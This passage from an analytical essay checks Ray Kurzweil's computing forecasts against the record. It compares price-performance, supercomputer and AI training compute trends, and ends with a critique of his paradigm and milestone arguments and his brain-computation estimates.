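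Clock speeds had doubled with each generation of chips, as the Intel engineer Rusu (2001) showed in a chart of the company's processors. According to Kahng, smaller transistors accounted for only a factor of 1.4. Engineers got the other factor of 1.4 by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer transistors in each clock tick. They could do this only a limited number of times, because each step needs some time for overhead. Steps therefore have a practical minimum length, and chips were getting close to it.

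People in the industry knew all this. Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned chip designers of "fundamental power limitations" in his speech *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger 2001), and Kahng's group had already dropped the assumption that clock speeds would double with each generation. Yet the numbers in the industry's roadmap, the ITRS, barely reflected this. Between the 2001 and 2003 editions, the industry raised the voltage it expected in 2016 from 0.4 to 0.8 volts, which quadruples the energy used each time a transistor switches. It also raised the clock speed it expected for that year, and together the two changes multiply the power per transistor by about 5.5. The 2007 edition was the first to cut the growth of clock speeds to about 8 percent a year, or roughly twofold per decade, to keep chips under 200 watts.

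Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A core that runs at 80 percent of its former clock speed can run on about 80 percent of the voltage, so by the formula it uses about half the power (0.8 × 0.8² = 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and do 1.6 times the work, as long as the job can be split between them. The fastest supercomputer of 2026 applies this approach on a much larger scale, with chips that have 304 cores each and run at only 1.55 GHz, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), part of a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

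Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. Calculations per watt doubled about every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but by 2015 the doubling time was about 2.5 years, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*. The gain per decade thus fell from about a hundredfold to about sixteenfold.

The end of Dennard scaling also removed half of Kurzweil's explanation for yearly doubling, which needed transistors to double in speed as well as in number. Without the gain in speed, computing power doubles only every two years.

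### What $1,000 bought in 2023

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ cps around 2023. He later presented an updated chart, covering 1939 to 2023, in *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners. The last machine on the chart, which he called "a Google computer", delivers 130 billion cps per inflation-adjusted dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is about 1/150 of his forecast. His fitted formula gives this value for the beginning of 2017, so by his own formula progress was six or seven years behind schedule.

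The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) uses the appendix to Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), to identify the machine as Google's TPU v5e, a chip built for AI. The essay correctly puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude. The shortfall is 77-fold against the 10¹⁶ cps in Kurzweil's 2005 book and 154-fold against the figure in the 2001 essay. Inflation changes this only a little. American prices rose by about 70 percent between 2001 and 2023, so if Kurzweil meant 2001 dollars, the larger shortfall shrinks to about 90-fold.

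Newer chips have closed some of the gap. In a 2024 talk (transcript published by The Singju Post), Kurzweil mentioned an Nvidia chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar on the same scale, or 5 × 10¹⁴ cps for $1,000. This is still only about one-fortieth of his forecast for 2023.

The shape of the curve has changed too. The points on Kurzweil's 2001 chart bent upward, but he described the updated chart on the radio program Science Friday as "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means plain exponential growth. Going from 0.000007 cps per dollar in 1939 to 130 billion in 2023 takes a doubling every nineteen months on average, or about 86-fold growth per decade. That is impressive over 84 years, but it is far below a thousandfold per decade, and the growth rate isn't increasing. The new book makes no numerical forecasts of price-performance, according to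 *Halfway to the Singularity*.

### Why the same chip has several prices and speeds

A figure like 1.3 × 10¹⁴ depends on what counts as a calculation. Scientific programs mostly store each number in 64 bits, which is enough for about sixteen decimal digits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes far fewer transistors, so a chip can do many more multiplications at once. Neural networks still work well with less precision, and chipmakers have built special circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

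*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post in defense of Kurzweil's curve, lists speeds and prices for several chips. Readers added further speeds in the comments. The results per $1,000 differ by a factor of almost 400:

| Chip | Type of calculation | cps for $1,000 | Shortfall from 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 2.2 × 10¹² | 9,000-fold |
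| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 390-fold |
| AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 7.9 × 10¹³ | 250-fold |
| Google TPU v5e | 8-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 240-fold |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 155-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 48-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 24-fold |

The RTX 4090 and the RX 7600 are video game graphics cards that cost far less than the H100. "Skipping zeros" refers to a feature that doubles a chip's rated speed if half the numbers in certain positions are zero. These speeds are all theoretical peaks, and real programs run slower because they spend time waiting for data from memory.

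The 8-bit rows are the fair comparison because Kurzweil's forecast assumed the simple calculations used in neural networks, at a hundredth of the ordinary cost or less. He was not far off, since the H100's 8-bit circuits are 59 times as fast as its general-purpose ones. But his forecast already included this gain, so it would be a mistake to count it again as a reason why progress will be faster than expected.

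Prices are uncertain for a different reason. Google does not sell its TPUs, so anyone who wants a price has to infer it from the rent. The forum post gives $4,730 for a TPU v5e, and Kurzweil's figure implies about $3,000 if he used the same speed. The choice of method can make a much larger difference. In 2018 Google rented out TPUs with a speed of 180 trillion calculations per second for $6.50 an hour, and AI Impacts calculated that they delivered about one billion calculations per second per dollar. That result matches the speed divided by the cost of renting one around the clock for three years, about $171,000. The rent covers electricity, buildings and Google's profit as well as the chip, and assuming six years of rent instead of three would halve the price-performance.

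Purchase prices include profits too. One commenter on the post cited reports that Nvidia kept 80 to 90 percent of the price of an H100, and argued that at manufacturing cost $1,000 would buy more than 10¹⁵ cps. Even 10¹⁵ cps would be only a twentieth of the predicted figure. Another commenter replied that the price also has to pay for research on the next chip, and that AMD had earned only $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue and had little room to cut prices.

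The post claims that Kurzweil's trend "has persisted essentially unabated" through 2023. Its evidence is a new point, the RX 7600, on a chart that covers more than a century, where a hundredfold error is easy to overlook. A commenter who had designed chips looked at the record prices instead. The first hundredfold improvement after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one after that took eleven. Growth per decade therefore fell from about 2,000-fold to 170-fold to 66-fold.

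Researchers who used larger sets of prices found slower growth still. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015, since updated) puts long-run growth at tenfold every four years over the previous quarter century, or about 300-fold per decade. But from 2011 to 2017 the cheapest hardware improved only tenfold every ten to sixteen years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the price-performance of graphics processors, which most AI runs on, doubled every 2.1 years for those made for machine learning and every 2.5 years for general ones. Those rates equal 27-fold and 16-fold growth per decade.

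The newest measurement is higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, a rate that would give a 54-fold increase over a decade. The figure covers 24 chips and reflects which ones buyers spent their money on. Performance per dollar hardly rose until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled when Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market, so three years is a short time to judge the trend by. If the trend continued from Kurzweil's value for 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ cps in about 2036, thirteen years later than predicted.

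### The fastest machine

Supercomputer forecasts did better, at least at first. The TOP500 list ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. This test, called Linpack, gives a measured speed rather than a theoretical one.

| Operations per second | Forecast | First on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2005 (IBM's plan, in Kurzweil's 2001 essay) | June 2008 |
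| 10¹⁶ | 2011 (Japan's technology ministry) | November 2011 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2010 (Kurzweil, one human brain) | June 2013 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2011–2015 (Neild and Pearson) | June 2022 |

Japan met its target with the K computer in the year it had named. Kurzweil was about three years too early, which is a small error for a forecast made in 2001. His two milestones imply 400-fold growth per decade, and the speed of the leading machine grew 330-fold from June 2006 to June 2016. Growth then slowed sharply. The American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations per second seven years after the end of BT's forecast window.

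LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, leads the TOP500 list in 2026. In June it reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 80 percent of its theoretical peak, and was the first on the list to exceed 2 × 10¹⁸, according to TOP500 (2026). That is 24 times the speed of the leading machine of June 2016. LineShine kept first place in November, when only 27 of the 500 systems on the list were new, the fewest ever, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It also ranked first on a second test, in which the processors must constantly fetch data from memory, with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundredth of its Linpack speed.

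The list is no longer a good guide to where the most computing power is, because companies that build data centers for AI seldom submit them for it. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, Epoch AI estimates. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the whole site can perform about 1.5 × 10²¹. This is nearly 700 times LineShine's result, though 16-bit arithmetic is much easier and a data center's chips need not all work on the same problem at once. Epoch AI found that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

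Most of this growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months and their cost every thirteen months. For the same money, performance has risen by about a third per year.

### The world's total capacity

Kurzweil's date for the singularity depended on the total computing power produced by the world's computer factories. He expected price-performance to grow 2,500-fold in the 2020s and spending to grow tenfold between 2005 and 2030, or about 2.5-fold per decade. Together, these would increase the factories' output a little over 6,000-fold in the 2020s.

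When Kurzweil made his forecast, the world's computing capacity was growing quickly, and the growth was accelerating. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who found that capacity rose 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. The last figure is equivalent to a thousandfold increase per decade. Extending this accelerating growth to the mid-2040s gives Kurzweil's figure of 10³⁵ cps.

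Good figures for recent years exist only for AI chips. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Together they could perform about 3 × 10²² calculations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. By Kurzweil's formula, $1 trillion would buy 10²⁶ in 2026, over 3,000 times as much. At $30,000 each, 15 million H100s cost $450 billion, so lower spending explains only about a factor of two. Nearly all the rest of the gap is due to price-performance growing more slowly than the formula predicted.

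Kurzweil's spending forecast looks good. He expected spending on all computation to reach $1 trillion a year by 2030, and according to Epoch AI, investment in AI alone was already approaching that level in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, capacity would grow 9,500-fold in ten years, more than Kurzweil expected for the decade. Since a dollar buys 49 percent more computing power each year, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold per year to account for the rest. Epoch AI also found signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant, and it thinks they may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

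### Training compute

The compute used to train the largest language models is the one quantity that has grown at a rate of a millionfold per decade, and Kurzweil did not forecast it. According to Epoch AI, this compute has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over ten years, that rate would multiply it by about 10 million, with a range of 1 million to 60 million based on Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold per year.

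This is extrapolated from about six years, in which training compute rose around 10,000-fold. A longer comparison gives a similar rate. AlexNet, an image-recognition program that drew attention to neural networks in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations to train. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a billionfold increase in thirteen years, or roughly 8 million-fold per decade.

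This growth can be split into spending and computing power per dollar, or into the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The two breakdowns overlap because extra money pays for more chips and longer runs, so multiplying their factors together would count the same growth twice.

| Source of growth | Per year | Per decade |
|---|---|---|
| **By cost** | | |
| More money | 3.5-fold | 280,000-fold |
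| More calculation per dollar | 1.4-fold | 35-fold |
| **By equipment** | | |
| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 29-fold |
| Faster chips | 1.35-fold | 20-fold |
| More chips | 2.6-fold | 17,000-fold |

Epoch AI measured the growth in cost, running time and chip speed. The other two rows are what remains of a fivefold yearly increase once those are taken out. The row for more chips is therefore only approximate, and it includes any gain from switching to shorter number formats. New formats have taken three or four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI, so that gain arrives in jumps.

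Higher spending accounts for over three-quarters of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. The 35-fold gain from cheaper computing is close to Moore's law and far below a thousandfold. In Kurzweil's model, rising spending sped up the growth of knowledge, which made computing cheaper. Instead, companies bought far more computing while prices fell at an ordinary rate.

Growth of this type runs into limits that falling prices do not. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because developers would do better to start later with better hardware and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. The lengthening of runs accounts for about a fifth of the yearly growth in the table and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about a third of all growth since 2018. Developers could make up for the loss of this growth by using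 even more chips, but training compute is growing 5-fold per year and the supply of chips only 2.5-fold. At these rates, the largest run's share of the world's new computing capacity doubles every year.

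## Will a new kind of computer always take over?

The end of Moore's law would not refute Kurzweil, because he expected it by 2019. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil treated the integrated circuit as only the latest of several computing paradigms, or ways of building computers. His argument has four premises:

1. Computing has passed through five paradigms since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.
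2. Each paradigm followed an S-curve, and a successor arrived before growth stopped.
3. The combined curve therefore keeps accelerating.
4. The physical limits of computation are too remote to matter in this century.

Kurzweil knew the usual objection to such extrapolations, which is that exponential growth ends, as it does when rabbits in a new habitat such as Australia run out of food and space. He replied that technology draws on two resources, the tools that each stage provides for the next and the variety of the surroundings, which keeps offering new options. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he called both "essentially without limit". His best example is design software, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. But making chips also takes money, electricity and engineers, all of which can run short.

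### Kurzweil's 49 machines and Nordhaus's 253

Kurzweil described the 49 machines on his chart as famous. Choosing machines by fame could bias the sample, because machines often become famous for being unusually fast or cheap for their time.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus used a much larger set in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), with 253 devices for which he could find basic price and performance data, starting with calculation by hand. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one unit, rated early machines by how fast they add, and rated modern ones with standard test programs. Joining different tests could have distorted the result, so he checked it by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times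 as fast by his index.

The table converts his growth rates into growth per decade and compares them with Kurzweil's fitted formula.

| Period | Growth per decade, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Growth per decade, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 91-fold | 18 months | 23-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 70-fold | 20 months | 34-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 38-fold | 23 months | 54-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 9-fold | 39 months | 90-fold |
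| 1985–1995 | 1,700-fold | 11 months | 160-fold |
| from 1995 | 440-fold | 14 months | 310-fold |

The two agree well over the whole sixty years, with total growth of eleven or twelve orders of magnitude. Nordhaus's average since 1945 works out at about 57 percent a year. According to AI Impacts, an earlier version of his study gave 55 percent since 1940. These rates mean 80- to 90-fold growth per decade.

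The paths are very different, though. Kurzweil's curve speeds up every decade, while growth in Nordhaus's series slows each decade until 1985 and then jumps. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, but another long series that AI Impacts examined also slows in the 1970s and 1980s before speeding up again. The decade from 1985 is the only one in the table with growth of a thousandfold or more, and it ended a few years before Kurzweil wrote his essay. Kurzweil was about right that computing power was doubling every year, but he was extrapolating from the fastest period on record.

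Much of the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart comes from the oldest machines. By his formula, $1,000 bought 25,000 times as much computing in 1945 as in 1900. Nordhaus found almost no growth before 1945, and the growth he did find was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He warned that his early figures could contain large errors, since he considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of his pre-1940 technologies. But a 1946 contest in Tokyo supports his finding. A champion abacus user from Japan's postal ministry beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan, winning four of the five events.

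The speed-ups also don't match the changes of paradigm very well. The one around 1944 came with relays and vacuum tubes. But transistor computers arrived in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971, both while growth was slowing, and the speed-up after 1985 came without any new paradigm. Nordhaus remarked that the growth of the previous three decades had relied on "a largely unchanged core architecture". A defender of Kurzweil could answer that the microprocessor needed time to spread and had its full effect only when personal computers sold in the millions. That is plausible, but it means that a new paradigm can take about fifteen years to speed up growth.

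Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, explained the upward bend differently. In *The Singularity Myth*, he pointed out that Kurzweil finds a double exponential only when he divides performance by price (Modis, 2006). Performance rises along one S-curve and price falls along another, and their ratio can bend upward for a while. With other S-curves, the ratio can grow more slowly than a plain exponential. Modis therefore wanted forecasters to fit the two curves separately and then divide them.

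### Does the whole chain have a ceiling?

Kurzweil's history of computing includes only four changes of paradigm, which is a short record to base a law on. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors were each in use two to eight years before the technology they replaced dropped out. On that pattern, a technology that was going to replace the integrated circuit in 2019 should have been in use by the middle of the 2010s.

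Kurzweil also wrote that the time between paradigm shifts in technology halves every decade. Computing has not followed this pattern. The first four paradigms took 68 years, from the census machines of 1890 to the integrated circuit in about 1958, and the fifth alone has now lasted 68 years.

Modis argues that the chain as a whole must level off. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which growth depends both on the level X already reached and on how much of the ceiling M remains:

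dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

While X is small, the part in parentheses is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches M, growth slows to a stop. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that all natural growth follows this law and that small S-curves add up to a larger one with its own ceiling. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italy's railways in three waves. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and become shorter again as it nears its ceiling. He therefore takes shorter cycles, which Kurzweil sees as a sign of acceleration, as a sign that growth is nearing its limit. By Modis's rule, however, the long life of the integrated circuit suggests that computing is still somewhere around the middle of its large curve.

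Kurzweil agreed that the growth of computing must end one day, so he and Modis disagree only about when. Early data are a poor guide to the date. An exponential is higher than the logistic curve that matches its early growth by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the logistic's ceiling already reached. It is 11 percent higher at a tenth of the ceiling and twice as high at half the ceiling. Computers sold in the same year can differ tenfold in price-performance, and the two curves do not differ by that much until p reaches 90 percent.

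Modis's own results show how unreliable an estimated ceiling can be. Using twentieth-century data, he expected the world's population to level off at 9 billion, but data since the time of Christ gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion.

His forecasts for technology were too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before it reached its ceiling in the late 2020s. Intel's largest chip that year had about 3 billion transistors, so the ceiling would have been below 25 billion. Nvidia's H100 passed it in 2022 with 80 billion. He also thought the Internet rush was over for the time being, and expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent to only 33 percent in ten years. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

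Modis also estimated the ceiling from the "knee" of the curve, Kurzweil's word for the stage where growth starts to look explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no real knee, so he redefined it as the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. Using examples such as oil production, he argued that growth after this point cannot reach a hundredfold. Computing is a counterexample. Computers had already changed how banks, airlines and offices worked by 1985, and according to Nordhaus's figures, their price-performance rose more than a millionfold between then and 2006.

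### The sixth paradigm

In 2001, Kurzweil considered it obvious that the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional circuits. He argued that chips are flat, while the brain makes up for its slow connections by packing them into three dimensions. He estimated that a cubic inch of circuits made from carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, would be a million times as powerful as a human brain. He also listed optical, DNA and quantum computers. In 2008, he wrote that engineers were already designing cubes with thousands of layers of circuits.

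He was partly right about memory. Manufacturers now stack hundreds of layers of storage cells in a flash memory chip, and AI chips sit next to stacks of faster memory. The circuits that do the calculating are still mostly in one layer, and heat is a major reason. A thousand layers give off a thousand times as much heat as one, and that heat has to escape through almost the same surface. Stacking therefore helps only if each calculation uses less energy. Nanotubes are much further behind. Engineers at MIT built a working nanotube processor in 2019, but it had only about 14,000 transistors.

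By Kurzweil's definition, graphics processors and AI chips belong to the fifth paradigm rather than the sixth. They do thousands of simple calculations at once, whereas older processors did a few complicated ones in sequence. But they are still integrated circuits, and chipmakers improve them largely by fitting in more and smaller transistors. Kurzweil's example of a paradigm was "shrinking transistors on an integrated circuit", and he listed parallel processing separately, as an innovation in computer design.

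How fast AI chips have improved matters more than whether they are called a new paradigm. A new paradigm is supposed to restore the acceleration, but the price-performance of AI chips has grown far more slowly than a thousandfold per decade. Part of that growth cannot be repeated, because it came from using numbers with fewer bits. Chip designers have gone from 64-bit numbers to 4-bit ones in four halvings, and two more would leave a single bit, which cannot be halved again.

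If anything that keeps computing power growing counts as a new paradigm, the claim that one always arrives in time cannot turn out false, so it predicts nothing. Calling AI chips a new paradigm because they kept computing power growing has this problem.

### More researchers for every doubling

The argument from paradigms assumes, as Kurzweil's model does, that discoveries do not get harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of assumption on Moore's law and other cases.

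They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Moore's law is a convenient test of research productivity because the density of transistors kept doubling about every two years. If the number of researchers rose, the productivity of each must have fallen by the same factor. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and found that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

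Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, productivity halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep the same pace. If productivity had stayed constant, as Kurzweil assumed, 18 times as many researchers would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

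Doublings are the right unit here because Kurzweil's forecast is about doublings. A researcher today does add more transistors than ever, because doubling the density of a modern chip adds far more of them than doubling it did in 1971. Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity everywhere they looked, not only in chips. Nintil, a blog that reviewed their work, mentions a follow-up study that used the same method and found the same pattern outside the United States.

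Computing power could still keep growing. It grew for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. But the world economy grows by only about a third in a decade, so an industry that doubles its research effort in that time takes up a growing share of the world's money and talent.

### Limits in physics and limits in practice

Kurzweil is right that the most basic physical limit on computing is remote. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could run under the laws of physics. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, according to Einstein's formula E = mc², so its limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations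 per second, the figure Kurzweil cited. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the limit, because each gets less energy and runs more slowly.

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations per second, some 35 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit. Lloyd gave two reasons for the gap. Almost all of an ordinary computer's energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, where it can't be used for calculating. Ordinary computers also use billions of electrons to store one bit, which makes them reliable and possible to manufacture. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and warned that engineers might never reach his limits.

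Heat sets a much closer limit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, and the output doesn't always determine the inputs.

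This limit matters by the middle of the century. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2049. If such a machine erased only one bit per calculation, it would give off nearly 600 kilowatts of heat. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a day's electricity would cost more than the computer.

Lloyd cites Charles Bennett's 1973 proof that computers can do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so in principle avoid Landauer's limit. Kurzweil's forecast for 2049 therefore depends on reversible computing or something equally new, and no computer on the market works reversibly.

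Engineering and cost are the tightest limits. Kurzweil expected transistor features to be a few atoms wide by 2019, but in the mid-2020s the narrowest parts of a transistor were still about twenty atoms across. A factory for the most advanced chips costs $20 billion or more, and only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, still compete to build them. The industry could therefore stop shrinking transistors because it becomes unprofitable, well before it reaches a physical limit.

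### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil presented the growth of computing as one case of a wider "law of accelerating returns", which he applied to all of evolution, from the first cells to modern technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* he supported the law with a chart of milestones such as the origin of life, the first stone tools and the invention of printing. The chart shows how long ago each event happened and the time until the next one, which gets steadily shorter, from billions of years to decades.

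The data came from Modis, who became one of the chart's main critics. He had collected lists of milestones and was frank about their weaknesses. One list came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the Internet. Kurzweil added one more list that averaged thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources.

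A more basic problem is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis raised this himself in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would agree. If events seem less important the longer ago they happened, such a list will get more crowded toward the present even if history does not speed up.

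Modis's 28 combined milestones follow the pattern that fading memory would produce. Three fall between 1 billion and 10 billion years ago, three more between 100 million and 1 billion years ago, and two to four in each later tenfold step down to 100 years ago. When events are spread like this, the gaps between them are roughly proportional to their age and shrink toward zero at the date when someone draws up the list. A list from 1900 could have had the same shape, with the gaps vanishing around 1900. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since life consisted only of microbes for more than a billion years. But the chart does not distinguish real acceleration from the effect of memory, and combining fifteen lists does not help when all their authors lived at about the same time.

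Modis also fitted curves to the milestones, which gave dates that people could check. If the trend was exponential, new milestones should have come in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, and then so quickly that the total amount of change became infinite around 2022. If it was logistic, the next milestone was due in 2033 and later ones would come at growing intervals. Modis returned to the question twenty years later in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, found no milestones on the exponential dates and took this as support for the logistic curve.

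In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the arrival of AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052. If the AI milestone dates from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came eleven years before the date predicted by the logistic and thirteen years after the first date predicted by the exponential. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still fits a logistic to the milestones and suggests that the flow of new technology may soon slow. The exponential version has clearly failed, but the evidence for the logistic is thin, because the forecaster also decides what counts as a milestone.

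The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubted that technology had accelerated at all. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the information age and the birth-control pill. Readers answered with long lists of later inventions, from heart pacemakers to satellite navigation, and one complained that the result depends on which inventions a person selects. The same complaint applies to Kurzweil's milestones. Nordmann accepted that computing power had kept doubling, so his example is evidence against the wider law but not the computer curve.

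Nordmann did object to the way people extended that curve. Moore's law had held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, and other technologies had no such plan. Nordhaus, however, found fast growth from 1945, two decades before Moore described his law. Nordmann complained that enthusiasts applied the same growth to biology and the study of the brain, which he called extrapolating an extrapolation. In 2002 people could send 2 bits per minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University turned a paralyzed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words per minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation. That was far faster than in 2006, but if the trend from 2002 to 2006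 had continued, the speed in 2020 would have been more than 30,000 words per minute.

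## From computing power to intelligence

A forecaster can use a curve of computer prices to estimate when a given amount of computing power will be available at a given price. To predict when machines will reach human-level intelligence, the forecaster also has to estimate how much computing power would match a brain's and when someone will have the software to use it. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil thought $1,000 would buy enough hardware by about 2020 and that the software would take roughly a decade longer, so he dated human-level intelligence to the end of the 2020s.

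### The brain in calculations per second

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second, for a total of ten million detections per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions per second to do the retina's job. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up by volume gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

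Moravec's result depends heavily on how he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. His earlier estimate started from the same figure of a billion but was ten times lower because he scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain works much like the retina. Moravec knew this assumption was risky, but he had no better basis.

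In 2001 Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps). For his 2005 book he also collected estimates based, like Moravec's, on single regions of the brain. These ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ cps, and he used 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

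| Starting point | Scaled up by | Whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Retina: 10⁹ instructions per second | 10,000 (neurons) | 10¹³ |
| Retina: 10⁹ instructions per second | 100,000 (volume) | 10¹⁴ |
| Regions that locate sounds: 10¹¹ cps | 1,000 (neurons) | 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum: 10⁸ cps | 10 million (neurons) | 10¹⁵ |
| One connection: 200 signals per second, one calculation each | 10¹⁴ (connections) | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
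| One connection: 200 signals per second, 1,000 calculations each | 10¹⁴ (connections) | about 10¹⁹ |

Kurzweil thought a computer might need the 10¹⁹ in the last row to copy a particular person, including their memories and personality. Copying a person interested him for its own sake. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he told Rolling Stone, "A person is a mind file," and traces his interest in the subject to his father's early death.

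The low and high figures measure different things. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is the power a well-written program would need to do the brain's work, so it is useful only to someone who has such a program. Programs for detecting edges existed in 1998, but nobody had one for reasoning. The 10¹⁹ is the power needed to imitate the tissue in detail without knowing what each part does. The amount of hardware needed therefore depends on how much the programmers know.

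### What an error in the estimate costs

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of a million, but Kurzweil did not think this mattered much. The arithmetic behind his confidence is simple. If computing power doubles every T years, and the estimate is too low by a factor E, then

delay = T × log₂E

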